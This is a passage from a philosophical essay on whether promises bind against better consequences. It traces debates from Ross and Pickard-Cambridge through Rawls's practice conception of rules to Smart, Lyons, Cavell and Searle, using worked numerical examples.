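If *n* were 2, Ted would have to help Ed unless he could do more than 2,000 units of good for Belinda. Ross thought nobody could give *n* a definite value, but that it would be higher for a solemn, repeated promise than for one made casually and half attentively. He also thought a promise binds more strictly the more the promised service matters to the promisee, so cancelling a visit to a lonely sick friend is harder to justify than cancelling a theatre trip with people who will hardly notice one's absence. The formula explains why Ana should drive Ben to the airport. But however large *n* is, a large enough benefit will outweigh the promise, so Ross's view gives no guarantee that someone will keep a promise if he believes that keeping it would lead to catastrophe.

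W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who defended ideal utilitarianism in *Mind* in 1932, complained that Ross had no principle for weighing one duty against another and relied on the intuition of the moment. Ross replied that a view can have several principles without being inconsistent, and that a utilitarian also has to weigh the good an act does to one person against the harm it does to another. He admitted that his view is harder to apply than utilitarianism in borderline cases, because he must weigh the promise as well as the consequences. But in perhaps nine cases out of ten, he said, he can see at once that he ought to keep his promise, while a utilitarian has to examine every case for some slight advantage in breaking it.

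### How much harm does one breach do?

Pickard-Cambridge's main reply was that Ross had left out most of the harm of breaking a promise. According to Ross's summary, Pickard-Cambridge listed four evils. The promisee loses the benefit and is also disappointed. The promisor damages her reputation, which makes her less able to work with others and do good. And society suffers because people trust each other's promises less. If these harms total more than one unit, Ted does more good by helping Ed after all, and a utilitarian can agree with common sense.

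Pickard-Cambridge gave his own example, in which keeping a promise gives the promisee 1,000 units of good and breaking it gives someone else 1,002. The promisor should still keep the promise if the promisee would gain more than one unit of satisfaction from seeing it kept and suffer more than one unit of disappointment from seeing it broken.

Ross can answer this reply by changing the numbers. He can include the harm to Ed's feelings, Ted's reputation and public confidence in the total, and suppose that helping Belinda still comes out one unit ahead. A utilitarian must then tell Ted to break his promise, and Ross's objection is as strong as before. To explain why promises bind as strictly as people think, utilitarians need to show that the harm to public confidence is nearly always very large.

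Ross had already said in 1930 that he suspected utilitarians of exaggerating the effect of a single breach. Pickard-Cambridge answered that one should ask what would happen if people broke promises openly and others approved, rather than imagine an isolated breach that everyone condemns. He said that imitators would pour in and credit would be dead in about six months. Ross thought that this answer confused two questions. It may well be disastrous for the public to condone breaking promises, but a utilitarian who is deciding whether to break one promise may consider only what is likely to follow from breaking that one. A single breach will rarely lead people to condone promise-breaking in general, and a flagrant one may even have the opposite effect. Ross believed that after Germany violated Belgian neutrality in 1914, impartial observers were more convinced that states should observe treaties.

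Ewing's *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?* (1953) added two objections to arguments from bad example. First, a breach sets a bad example largely because people already think it wrong, so a utilitarian who uses the example to show that it is wrong is arguing in a circle. Second, a person can avoid setting an example by acting in secret. Rawls knew of no utilitarian except Pickard-Cambridge who had used the argument about damage to the practice, although he thought it went naturally with Moore's version of utilitarianism.

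Ross also denies that the promisee's disappointment explains the duty. Suppose a foreigner who claims to understand English perfectly misunderstands an idiom and, through no fault of Ross's, thinks Ross has promised him something. If Ross does not do it, the man will be just as disappointed as if Ross had promised. Ross might well help him out of kindness, but would not think himself bound as he is when he has given his word. This is also an objection to Godwin, who thinks an expectation matters in the same way whether or not it comes from a promise.

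Pickard-Cambridge also tried to show that Ross's view was too strict. In one case, two musicians are ill, and A has promised to put a new string on B's violin by five o'clock. A gets worse and can hardly bear to move. Pickard-Cambridge thinks that A surely need not string the violin. Ross agrees, but only because both men had assumed that A's condition would stay about the same. Ross thinks that if A had promised to do it however ill he was, he would still have a duty to try. On Pickard-Cambridge's view, A would be free as soon as his own pain outweighed B's disappointment, even though he had promised with that possibility in mind. Ross remarks that anyone receiving a promise would want to know whether it is an ordinary promise or "a Pickard-Cambridge promise".

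### The deathbed promise

Ross also described a promise whose breach would do none of the usual harm. In his 1930 version, as Rawls reports it, two men are dying alone and one makes a promise to the other. In the more detailed version from Ross's 1939 lecture, a dying man, A, gives his property to B, who promises to pass it on to C. C knows nothing about A's wishes or the promise, and B believes that the dead know nothing of what happens to the living. After A dies, B thinks of someone who would make better use of the property than C.

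Given B's beliefs, A can't be disappointed, and neither can C, who expects nothing. No one else alive knows what B promised, so breaking the promise won't harm his reputation or reduce anyone's confidence in promises. It might make B more likely to break other promises, but Ross replies that this gives Pickard-Cambridge little support. If a person's overriding duty is to do the most good, B damages his character more by missing the chance to do it than by breaking his word. On this view, B may give the property to whoever would use it best, and may keep it if he honestly thinks he is that person. Ross says that honest people would call this an outrageous breach of trust.

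A utilitarian could argue that people's lives go worse if others ignore their wishes after they die, whatever B believes about it. That would restore one consequence in favor of keeping the promise to A, but a good enough use for the money could still outweigh it. Ross admitted that the case is artificial. He said that he did not need it to convince himself that promises bind, and that he had removed the usual consequences only for the sake of theorists who explain everything by them. Rawls later replied on behalf of utilitarianism that people often want to give and receive promises of this kind, and could not do so if the practice allowed B's excuse.

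### Harrod and the sum of many breaches

The economist Roy Harrod made better use of the idea that broken promises damage trust. In *Utilitarianism Revised*, Harrod (1936) accepted that a single breach may do almost no damage, but argued that many similar acts can do more harm together than the sum of their harms taken individually.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a town have each made a promise, and that each could do 2 units more good by breaking it, after allowing for the promisee's loss. The town's trust in promises can survive 100 breaches. If there are more, people stop accepting promises altogether, at a cost of 10,000 units. The results are then:

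- One breach: 2 − 0 = a gain of 2 units.
- A thousand breaches: (1,000 × 2) − 10,000 = a loss of 8,000 units.

A person who examined each breach by itself would find that none of them damaged trust, and would expect the thousand breaches to produce a gain of 2,000 units. Harrod concluded that utilitarians should consider what happens if everyone in similar circumstances does the same, and should condemn the whole class of breaches. His argument improves on Pickard-Cambridge's because it does not rely on any one breach doing much harm.

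But a single promisor in the town can still ask what this has to do with her. Her breach will cause the collapse of trust only if it is the 101st. If only a few other people have broken their promises, or if 500 have and trust is already gone, her breach will do 2 units of good and no further harm.

She may not know how many other breaches there are, so she has to consider the probability that hers will be the 101st. If that probability is *p*, the expected harm is *p* × 10,000, which is more than her gain of 2 units if *p* is greater than 1 in 5,000. Even a small risk may therefore give her a good utilitarian reason to keep her word. But the risk may be much smaller still if she knows that her neighbours nearly always keep their promises, or that nobody will find out about her breach. On this reasoning, she has less reason to be trustworthy the more trustworthy her neighbours are.

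Ewing tried to close this gap with an argument about taxes. He thought each person would miss the money more than the state would. If it is right for one person not to pay, it is right for everyone in the same position. It can't be right for all of them, because the results would be disastrous if they all stopped paying, so it isn't right for that one person either. Ewing thought the argument valid and its premises acceptable to utilitarians. But utilitarians also judge each act by its own consequences, which implies that the person should not pay. If they reply that she ought at least to be consistent, Ewing asks why, when being inconsistent does more good.

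Ewing believed that most people would say instead that she is being unfair, because she leaves others to make a sacrifice that she avoids. That is a reason to pay even if her own payment makes no difference. But it is a new kind of reason, because it depends on how people share burdens as well as on how much total good they produce. It also suits taxes better than Ana's promise. Ewing applies his argument only where contributing involves some hardship that a non-contributor avoids. Ana gives up her morning whether she drives to the airport or works at the food bank, and it is not obvious what burden she has left to anyone else.

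## Rawls's argument in "Two Concepts of Rules," 1955

Ross and Pickard-Cambridge disagreed about what a promisor would find if she added up all the consequences of breaking her promise. In "Two Concepts of Rules", Rawls objects that both assumed a utilitarian must let her decide that way. He thinks a utilitarian can recommend the practice of promising for its good results and still deny that a promisor may defend breaking a promise by the good results of breaking it.

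Rawls acknowledged that Hume, Austin and several philosophers of his own day had already distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. He thought people's repeated failure to notice the distinction needed explaining. He also wanted to show that utilitarianism fits ordinary moral judgments much better than its critics supposed, though he did not commit himself to the theory.

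### The judge and the legislator

Rawls introduces the difference with a boy who asks his father about prison. If the boy asks why J went to jail yesterday, the father will say that J robbed a bank and that a court tried him and found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father will say that it protects good people from bad ones, so that everybody can sleep at night. Neither reply answers the other question. For example, helping people sleep at night does not explain why J is in prison and his neighbour is not.

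Rawls connects the two questions with two offices, which are positions created by rules that give them certain powers and duties. A judge considers what the defendant did and the penalty the law attaches to it, while a legislator considers which laws and penalties will serve society in future. Philosophers had long argued over whether punishment is right because wrongdoers deserve to suffer, as retributivists hold, or because it does good in future, as utilitarians hold. Rawls gives the judge the retributivist's reasons and the legislator the utilitarian's. *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* (Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila, 2013) describes his solution as a synthesis of the two views, each suitably modified. He grants that the legislator's office is in a way more fundamental, because the judge carries out the legislator's will. But by setting up a criminal law, a legislature also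 sets up courts that punish people for what they have done.

The philosopher E. F. Carritt had objected in 1947 that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if cruel crimes were spreading, nobody could catch the criminals, and everyone would believe him guilty. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. Some institution would have to grant it, so he invents one and calls it "telishment". During a crime wave, senior judges may have an innocent man condemned whenever they think this best for society, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature. Such an institution looks very dangerous. The officials would be hard to check because their work depends on deceiving the public. People would not know whether a convict had committed a crime or whether to feel sorry for him, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Telishment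 would also make a poor deterrent. Rawls compares punishment to a system of prices, which cannot guide anyone's choices if the prices change at random. A utilitarian legislator would therefore almost certainly reject telishment, and a judge without the power to telish cannot defend a hanging by the good it will do. The argument depends on how people would behave. *24.231 Ethics Handout 16*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout on Rawls's paper, asks whether utilitarian considerations would definitely rule telishment out. Rawls says only that a utilitarian justification for it is most unlikely.

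### Why "it was best on the whole" is no defence

Ana's position is like the judge's. Anyone may ask whether the practice of promising does good and whether people should change it. But once Ana has promised Ben a lift to the airport, she holds the office of promisor, and the rules of the practice determine what defence she can offer if she does not turn up. Rawls thinks philosophers on both sides had treated promisors like Carritt's official, as people with unlimited authority to decide each case by its results.

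Rawls argues that promising would have no point if promisors had a general right to appeal to utility. People who promise "abdicate" their title to act on utilitarian and prudential considerations, so that they can tie down the future and coordinate their plans in advance. Suppose that on Monday Ben asks Ana to promise him her Friday morning, because he wants to be able to count on it. If she may still cancel when she finds a better use for the morning, he has gained little more than a forecast of what she will think best on Friday, which he could have had by asking what she planned to do. Rawls therefore sees obvious utilitarian advantages in a practice that denies promisors this right.

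Rawls argues that a principle can justify a practice even when people in the practice may not use that principle to decide what to do. He compares this to games. Someone can cite the pleasure or beauty of chess to argue for keeping or changing its rules, but a player in the middle of a game cannot properly cite these as his reason for making one move rather than another. Similarly, Rawls says that "the promisor is bound because he promised" and may not weigh the merits of the particular case.

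Ana may still deliberate on Friday morning, but only about whether one of the practice's own defences applies to her. (For a discussion of these defences, Rawls refers his readers to Sidgwick.)

To show that promisors lack this general defence, Rawls imagines a man who is asked why he broke a promise and replies simply that breaking it was best on the whole. Rawls thinks we would wonder whether this man knew what it means to say "I promise". An adult would correct a child who gave the same excuse, and children learn what a promise is partly through such corrections.

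Rawls stipulates that the man is sincere and that his belief is reasonable, so his argument is very different from the usual utilitarian advice to follow rules because one may miscalculate. Hume, too, relied largely on people's greed and partiality to explain why the rules of justice must not bend. A promisor can answer such warnings by being careful or by having somebody impartial check her reasoning, but this doesn't answer Rawls, because he doesn't claim that she is mistaken about the results.

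Rawls agrees with Ross that it is wrong to defend breaking a promise by a general appeal to consequences, so he can agree that Ted must help Ed rather than Belinda. Ross thought this verdict refuted utilitarianism, but Rawls thinks it counts only against utilitarians who let promisors apply the utilitarian principle directly.

Ross had also supposed that breaking one promise might secure a good greater than the value of the whole practice of promising. Rawls finds this hard to assess because Ross does not describe such a case. He suspects that a fully described case would either fall under one of the practice's exceptions or involve circumstances so peculiar that the practice no longer applied. Neither possibility would require a general appeal to consequences.

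### Severe consequences and changed circumstances

Both suggestions depend on the practice allowing for unusual cases, and Rawls leaves a good deal of room for them. He thinks a utilitarian will want every practice to include the defence that following its rules would have had extremely severe consequences. He also thinks practices must rely to some extent on people's good sense and make some concession to hard cases.

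Rawls also thinks that any set of rules presupposes background circumstances in which people expect to apply it, and that nobody could list them all in advance. If these circumstances change, a promisor's obligation may lapse under the practice, even though no rule covers her case and the promisee has not released her. Rawls gives no example, but Ross's two sick musicians would fit, since both had assumed that the promisor would get no worse.

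These concessions fall well short of the case-by-case test, but Rawls does not say how severe the consequences must be. Ana's family and Ben's might argue about whether a sick aunt would excuse her from driving him. Rawls thinks such disagreements have limits, because any practice that deserves to be called promising will exclude the defence that breaking the promise was best on the whole.

Rawls also does not discuss probabilities, which matter a good deal in the case of the AI researcher with his one-in-a-million estimate. Rawls's defence most naturally covers severe consequences that would actually have followed, or very probably would have, such as a drowning on a flooded road. If a utilitarian rewrote the defence in terms of expected value, so that a tiny chance of an enormous harm counted as severe, promisors who worried about remote catastrophes could invoke it nearly whenever they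 liked, and promisees would again have to rely on the promisor's latest estimate. A utilitarian who accepts Rawls's account of what promises are for therefore has a good reason to reject this change.

### Rules as summaries and rules as practices

Rawls suggests that able philosophers missed the difference between a practice and the acts within it because they had the wrong picture of rules in mind. He calls this picture the summary conception. On this view, people first decide each case directly by asking what will have the best results. As similar cases recur and people keep deciding them the same way, they eventually formulate a rule that reports what they have found to be best in cases of that sort. Austin's handy summaries and Mill's signposts are rules of this kind, and Rawls suspects that Moore also thought of moral rules in this way.

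Rawls's alternative is the practice conception, on which rules define an activity. One reason people set up practices is that, in many areas of life, deciding everything case by case leads to confusion, and trying to coordinate by predicting one another's decisions is bound to fail. They therefore establish public rules and teach them to anyone who wants to take part. On this conception, a utilitarian applies the principle of utility to the rules themselves.

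The two conceptions differ on whether rules or cases come first. Rawls illustrates the summary conception with someone deciding whether to tell a dying patient what his illness is. She decides on utilitarian grounds not to answer truthfully, and after several such cases adopts this as a rule. The cases come first here, because people could fall ill, ask questions and receive false answers even if nobody had ever thought of the rule.

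Rawls argues that the rules of a practice come before the acts they define. A woman on her own in a field can throw a ball, run, swing a piece of wood shaped like a bat and slide into a bag, but she cannot strike out or steal a base, because those acts are possible only in a game of baseball. Rawls considers the objection that a practice can't come before the acts that make it up, since baseball would not exist if nobody had ever played it. He agrees that a plan for a practice is not yet a practice, but replies that each particular stolen base still presupposes the game.

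The conceptions also differ on who may question a rule. If a rule only summarises past decisions, anyone may question it at any time, because those decisions may have been mistaken or the present case may be different. People need such rules because they cannot calculate quickly and faultlessly, so a society of perfectly rational utilitarians would have none. On the summary conception there is only one office, that of a rational person looking for the best result in each case, and she holds it whether she follows the rule or ignores it. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout raises the question of whether a rule of thumb can be of any use if people can question it every time. It can save Ana time if she rarely questions it, but it does less for Ben, because it gives him no ground for complaint when she does.

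People who are taking part in a practice have no such freedom. Rawls imagines a batter who asks, "Can I have four strikes?" The others will assume that he wants to know the rule, and will tell him that he gets three. Suppose he then explains that he knew this, but thinks that on this occasion it would be best on the whole for him to have four. Rawls says that this would be "most kindly taken as a joke". (He adds a joke of his own, about Jeremy Bentham playing cricket and explaining that he runs between the wickets because it is best on the whole.)

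The batter may be right that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, and he is free to campaign for the change. But he would then be acting as a reformer rather than a batter, and a batter cannot change the rules during his own turn at the plate, however good his arguments are. Rawls thinks that promisors, too, may criticise the practice of promising and propose changes to it, but may not decide their own cases as if others had already accepted those changes.

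Finally, the two conceptions differ on what counts as an exception. On the summary conception, people adopt a rule because it usually gives the right answer, or because they would make more mistakes without it. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100, and people who decide for themselves get only 90 right. They should generally follow the rule, but the five cases it gets wrong are exceptions, and someone who can recognise one has good reason to set the rule aside.

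The rule about three strikes has no success rate of this kind, because no right number of strikes exists apart from the rules. Rawls says that an exception to a rule of a practice is "a qualification or further specification of the rule". In baseball, for example, the batter may in certain situations run for first base if the catcher fails to catch the third strike. This exception is part of the full rule, and it applies whether or not it improves a particular game. On Rawls's view, the defence of coercion is likewise part of the rule that people must keep their promises, but Ana's plan to help at the food bank is not.

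Rawls thinks it absurd to regard the rule about promises as a summary of past cases. If it were one, people would have adopted it after noticing that keeping promises usually turned out well. But nobody could have made a promise until people already understood that a person who promises is to keep her word, so there would have been no cases to learn from. "I promise" is a performative utterance, meaning that saying it in the right circumstances is making a promise, but only where the practice of promising exists. Hume had argued for much the same conclusion when he denied that people without conventions could understand a promise.

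### The son's promise to his dying father

Rawls describes a more realistic version of Ross's deathbed promise. A son promises his dying father that he will handle the estate in a certain way, and nobody else knows of the promise. As in Ross's case, breaking it would not harm public trust, but it seems as binding as any other promise.

Rawls replies in a footnote. At first sight the son holds the office of promisor, and the practice does not let promisors weigh their cases on general utilitarian grounds, secretly or otherwise. Rawls doesn't decide whether the son has any right to change offices now and think about the matter as a reformer. If the son does so, he must ask whether the practice should allow a general utilitarian defence for promises of this sort. Rawls thinks the son will find good utilitarian reasons why it should not, since people often want to ask for and give promises that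 will hold after the promisee's death, and such a defence would prevent this. The son will therefore want to leave the practice as it is, so as a promisor he must keep his word.

On this reply, the son must evaluate a rule rather than his single breach, which may do no harm if nobody ever discovers it. Rawls requires the rules of a practice to be publicly known, even when a particular promise is secret. If the rule let children do whatever they think best with the estate, dying parents would know this in advance and have little reason to ask for the promise. The same requirement excludes Sidgwick's secret exceptions, because a defence that does good only while nobody hears of it cannot be a public rule.

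Rawls's reply shows that the son could not honestly recommend a rule that allowed what he wants to do. It does not show that breaking the promise would have worse results than keeping it. Rawls can admit that the results might be better, since he holds that a promisor may not decide by comparing them. A son who only wants to do the most good with this estate, and has no interest in reforming the practice, could accept all of this and still ask why he should act on the rule.

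### How far the argument extends

Rawls thinks that some rules define practices and others are rules of thumb. He expects many borderline cases, and cites Ludwig Wittgenstein on how fluid concepts like that of a game are. In the last footnote, he warns readers not to assume that the practice conception applies to many so-called moral rules. He feels that practices define relatively few actions in moral life, and that the conception is more helpful for understanding law and arguments that resemble legal ones than for understanding more complex moral arguments.

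Rawls's argument obviously does not apply to cruelty. People can hurt one another without any social practice that defines hurting, so someone who thinks that a cruel act would do good on the whole has not misunderstood a practice. If her reasoning is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason. Rawls can therefore treat promising this strictly without claiming that morality in general works this way. But he thought it "beyond question" that promising and punishment are practices, and most of his argument depends on this.

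Rawls also expected some readers to take him for a conservative who thinks that people act rightly whenever they do what their society's practices require. He calls this interpretation "entirely wrong". He says his point is a logical one about how people can justify acts that a practice defines, and that it has no implications for whether they should accept their society's practices. "One can be as radical as one likes", as long as one's target is the practice and people's acceptance of it. On Rawls's view, Godwin could argue that people should make fewer promises, but he could not use that argument to defend breaking one.

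### What "I promise" means and what a strict practice achieves

Rawls relies on two claims and moves quickly between them. The first is that the concept of a promise excludes the defence that breaking it was best on the whole. The second is that people do better with a practice that excludes this defence than with one that allows it. For example, right after describing the child who does not yet understand what a promise is, he adds that the practice would lose its point if it allowed the child's excuse. The two claims support different conclusions, and a careful promisor could accept either one while doubting the other.

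If the claim about meaning is right, Ana's explanation that the food bank needed her does not count as a defence within the practice, just as the batter's reason for wanting a fourth strike does not count in baseball. It also follows that critics were mistaken to think that utilitarians must allow every promisor to decide by results. A utilitarian may approve of a practice that denies promisors this authority, and utilitarianism does not require him to restore it.

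But the claim about meaning can't show that Ana ought to drive to the airport. She might say that she knows what a promise is and has no accepted excuse, but is going to the food bank anyway because she will do more good there. She may be behaving badly, but she doesn't seem confused about the word "promise". Godwin objected to promises largely because he understood that they restrict what people may do later.

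The comparison with baseball is also less helpful here. Nothing the batter does will count as taking a fourth strike, so he can't break the rule the way Ana can break her promise. In the MIT OpenCourseWare handout's version of the example, the batter is a child. It may make no sense to ask whether a fourth strike is justified, but the pitcher can still ask whether to throw the child the ball again. People can throw a ball outside the game, just as they can go to a food bank outside the practice of promising. Ana can therefore ask whether she should go, whatever going counts as within that practice.

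Árdal (1981) accepts that nobody can make sense of "this is a promise" without presupposing certain conventions, an insight he finds already in Hume. He questions whether the rules of the practice also settle whether someone ought to keep a particular promise. *The Varieties of Normativity*, an essay on social institutions, contains a similar criticism of John Searle, who argued that one can derive an "ought" from the fact that someone has promised. The criticism is that Searle's derivation concerns only the meaning of the word "promise", and that the obligation it yields falls short of a moral one. Searle himself admitted that it is a separate question whether the institution of promising is good or evil, as is whether outside considerations override the obligations people undertake in it. The essay also includes the complaint that Rawls turned utilitarianism into a logical doctrine. This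 is a fair description of his claim about meaning, and he would not have minded the word "logical", but his claim about usefulness is not a matter of logic.

That second claim can support a moral conclusion, at least for people who think results matter. It gives them a reason to maintain a practice in which "it was best on the whole" is no excuse, to teach it to their children, and to blame those who offer the excuse. The reason depends on facts about how people plan and cooperate, so it would disappear in a society where people gained nothing from being able to rely on one another's word, though few societies are like that.

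The claim is most convincing against a practice that excuses promisors whenever they judge that a breach would do slightly more good, since such a practice would hardly be worth having. Rawls does not compare his strict practice with one that also excuses breaches when the gain is large and obvious to everybody, even when keeping the promise would not be disastrous. That practice might well be useful, and since Rawls already allows a defence of extremely severe consequences, he can't rule it out merely by saying that promisors must not appeal to results. He would have to argue that people could not rely on such promises enough, or that promisors would abuse the defence. Utilitarian reasoning therefore supports a fairly strict practice of promising, but Rawls has not shown exactly how strict it should be.

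"Two Concepts of Rules" also supports the practice of promising mainly from the legislator's point of view. Ana might agree that the practice is excellent and should never allow her excuse, but still point out that breaking its rule this Friday will do more good. Critics soon complained that a utilitarian who kept the rule in such a case would be guilty of rule worship. By 1971 Rawls had come to explain the duty to keep promises by fairness to the other participants in the practice, a reason that applies directly to Ana.

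## Objections to Rawls, 1956 to 1979

Smart (1956) made the complaint about rule worship a year after Rawls's paper. *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* defended act utilitarianism, which Smart called extreme, against rule utilitarianism, which he called restricted. Smart was arguing against Stephen Toulmin, P. H. Nowell-Smith and others rather than Rawls, but his complaint applies to any utilitarian who tells Ana to keep her promise when she knows that breaking it would do more good.

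### The almanac and the jockey club

Smart imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases. He agrees that someone who is in a hurry, or who may be biased, should follow it. But suppose she has worked out the consequences, has good reason to trust her calculations, and finds that this case is an exception. Smart thinks that if she still follows the rule when breaking it would prevent avoidable misery, she is treating it as "a sort of idol".

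Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, whose tables save sailors from doing the astronomy themselves. Smart changes the example so that the sun and planets occasionally move irregularly. The tables are then right only 99 per cent of the time, while a long direct calculation is always right. A navigator short of time would be sensible to use the tables, but one who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to rely on them instead.

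Smart's example resembles Ross's deathbed case. He has promised a friend, dying on a desert island, to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's trust. Smart admits that breaking it will slightly damage his habit of keeping promises, and that he will have to lie whenever people ask what his friend wanted. He still thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital.

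Smart adds that in practice he would almost certainly keep the promise, and that if he broke it and the truth came out, it would be rational for other people to condemn him. He sees no contradiction, because condemning someone is a separate act with its own consequences. Similarly, he would praise a man who saved a stranger from drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, even if the stranger turned out to be Hitler, because it is good to have people who are willing to rescue others.

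Rawls has a good reply to Smart's comparison of moral rules to a nautical almanac. The almanac's tables can be wrong because a ship has a position whether or not anyone publishes tables, but on the practice conception the rule about promises is not an estimate of something that exists without it. The dying friend in Smart's example presumably asked for a promise so that Smart would not later send the money wherever he thought best.

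But Smart's objection does not depend on comparing rules to an almanac. He could agree that the rule is not a summary of past cases and still ask why he should follow it now that he is alone with the fortune. He does not think it is enough that keeping promises usually has the best results, and he compares this reasoning to picking a man to play cricket for Australia because all his brothers have played.

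The rule of the road seems to be a harder case for Smart. Drivers in Britain keep left only because that is the rule, and a rule to keep right would have worked as well. Smart replies that in a country of anarchists who always did the opposite of what they were told, a driver who knew the rule was to keep left should keep right. The rule matters only because it helps her predict what other drivers will do. Nobody is waiting to see what Smart does with the fortune, so a rule can't guide him in that way.

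A rule utilitarian might reply that giving the money to the hospital is still wrong, even if it is the most rational thing to do. Smart says he would let his opponent call it wrong, since he is interested in how it is most rational to act. A better reply would give Smart a reason that does not depend on results. Perhaps his friend has a claim on him, or perhaps, as Rawls came to think, he owes it in fairness to the other people who keep the practice going. Joseph Raz later argued that a promise excludes some of the promisor's other reasons. A strict utilitarian can't accept the friend's claim or the appeal to fairness as a basic reason, so Smart's objection succeeds against Rawls if Rawls has only utilitarian reasons to offer.

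But this objection succeeds only when the promisor knows that she is right. Smart expects that a man considering divorce will exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, and advises him to trust ordinary morality. No one has checked the AI researcher's estimate, and the researcher works for a company that wants to sell the model. Smart could consistently tell the researcher to wait for the evaluator.

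In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Smart extended the charge of rule worship to some philosophers who do not base moral rules on results at all. But he thought the most attractive views of this kind differed from utilitarianism because of some principle of justice or fairness.

### Lyons and the rule with every good exception

Smart ended his 1956 paper by describing how rule utilitarianism could quickly turn back into act utilitarianism. Toulmin had said that people may decide a case on its merits when two rules conflict. If "do whatever has the best results" is one of the rules, it will conflict with the rule about promises whenever keeping a promise would not have the best results. The promisor may then decide the case on its merits.

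Rule utilitarians can avoid this by leaving that rule out. The American philosopher David Lyons, in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), showed that leaving it out is not enough when they judge each rule by what would happen if everyone followed it exactly.

His argument works by adding exceptions to the rule "keep your promises". If there is some kind of situation, *C*, in which breaking a promise does more good than keeping it, then "keep your promises except in *C*" is a better rule. If everyone conforms, both rules lead to the same acts outside *C*, but the rule with the exception leads to better acts inside *C*. The same reasoning justifies an exception for every other kind of situation in which a breach would do more good. The finished rule is to keep promises except when breaking them has better results, so it requires exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism, though for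 a different reason.

Harrod's town, where each of 1,000 people gains 2 units by a breach but more than 100 breaches cost 10,000, seems to be a counterexample. Lyons's answer is that what other people are doing is part of each person's situation. Suppose the townspeople decide one at a time, and each knows how many have already broken their promises. Compare three rules that they might all follow:

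- Always keep your promise: a gain of 0.
- Always break it: a loss of 8,000, as before.
- Break it unless exactly 100 others have already broken theirs: 100 × 2 = a gain of 200.

The rule that mentions the hundred breaches has the best results, and it requires each person to do what an act utilitarian in her place would do.

This is awkward for Rawls because he says that the full statement of a practice's rule includes its exceptions. A critic can therefore keep adding exceptions to the rule about promises until it lets Ana go to the food bank.

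Rawls can answer that the rules of a practice must be public, and that people have to learn them, apply them and trust others to do so. Lyons himself did not extend his argument to theories that judge rules by the results of people's accepting them. Acceptance makes a difference because people apply exceptions badly. Imagine a year in which people make 1,000 promises, and in ten cases a breach would do 50 units more good. A strict rule gives up 10 × 50 = 500 units. If parents and teachers add an exception for such cases, promisors use it correctly ten times, but they also use it 40 times when they shouldn't, losing 20 units each time. The net result of adding the exception is

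(10 × 50) − (40 × 20) = a loss of 300 units,

even before counting the promisees who now make other arrangements in case the exception comes up. The strict rule is better here. But if promisors made only 20 mistakes, the exception would gain 100 units, and a utilitarian would need to show that the harm to promisees was greater than that. Lyons's argument therefore does not show that the best public rule must permit Ana's excuse. Whether it should is partly a question about how often people misjudge.

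The reply still leaves rule utilitarians open to Smart's objection. They can answer Lyons only by disagreeing with act utilitarians about some acts, and Smart asks why anyone should do the act with the worse results. Under the strict rule, promisors must keep their word even in the ten cases where a breach would have done good, and a promisor who recognises such a case can ask the same question.

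Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, thought that these disputes had little practical importance, because act utilitarians appeal to rules of thumb, rule utilitarians make allowances for how people really behave, and both recommend much the same conduct. That is probably true of most acts, but promisees have more reason than other people to care about the difference. Ben, for example, has to decide on Thursday whether to book a taxi, so he will want to know whether Ana regards her promise as settled.

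### Cavell on games without umpires

Stanley Cavell, in *The Claim of Reason* (1979), attacked the comparison between promising and games. When a batter and a pitcher disagree about whether a pitch was a strike, the umpire decides, and the rule book lists the circumstances that matter. Promising has no umpire, and nobody could write a complete list of the defences for breaking a promise. If Ana promises to meet Ben but fails to turn up because her sister rang in tears, Ben may think this a good reason, or he may think she could have rung him from the car, and they have no rule book in which to look up the answer.

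Cavell does not think a better rule book would fill this gap. When Ana explains herself, she shows Ben what she is prepared to take responsibility for, and he has to decide whether he can respect that. If she tells him she broke her promise because it was best on the whole, he will understand her. He may conclude that she is high-minded, or cold, or not someone to rely on for lifts, but he need not doubt that she knows what a promise is.

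Rawls had admitted much of this in advance. He needs only the claim that "it was best on the whole" is not among the accepted excuses for breaking a promise, and a list of excuses can exclude that one even if the list is open-ended. A dinner guest may have more good reasons for leaving early than any host could list, but everyone knows that hearing of a slightly better dinner elsewhere is not one of them.

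The lack of an umpire may even help Rawls's argument about usefulness. In baseball, a vague rule does limited harm because someone other than the batter applies it. But Ana has to judge her own excuse on Friday morning, before Ben knows that anything is wrong. The vaguer the defences are, the more Ben depends on her judgment, which he hoped to avoid by asking her to promise. So he has good reason to want some defences excluded beforehand.

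Cavell's objection is stronger against Rawls's suggestion that a person who offers this excuse may not understand the word "promise". Correcting a child who offers it is more like teaching her to take other people seriously than like explaining how many strikes a batter gets.

### Searle's five dollars

Even if Ana agrees about what counts as a promise, she may still ask why she should keep one. In "How to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'" (1964), the American philosopher John Searle tried to show that the answer follows from facts. He was opposing the widely held view that no statement about what someone ought to do follows from factual statements alone. His derivation has five steps:

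1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle supplies further premises to connect the steps. He gets from the words to the promise by adding that Jones spoke seriously, in circumstances where such words count as promising. He gets from the promise to the obligation by adding that promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation. He also assumes that other things are equal, so that, for example, Smith has not released Jones. Searle thought that none of these additions was a moral premise. Like Rawls, he held that some rules create the activities they govern, and that within such activities people can state facts that would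 not exist without those rules, such as that Jones has promised.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, objected in "The Promising Game" (1964) to the premise that promising creates an obligation. An anthropologist could report that a society treats anyone who says "I promise" as having an obligation, without accepting the society's rules herself. If she adds in her own voice that someone who promised to pay ought to pay, she endorses those rules, but she can accept any definition of promising without endorsing them. Similarly, the rules of baseball require a batter who is out to leave the field, but this gives him a reason to leave only if he has some reason to play by the rules.

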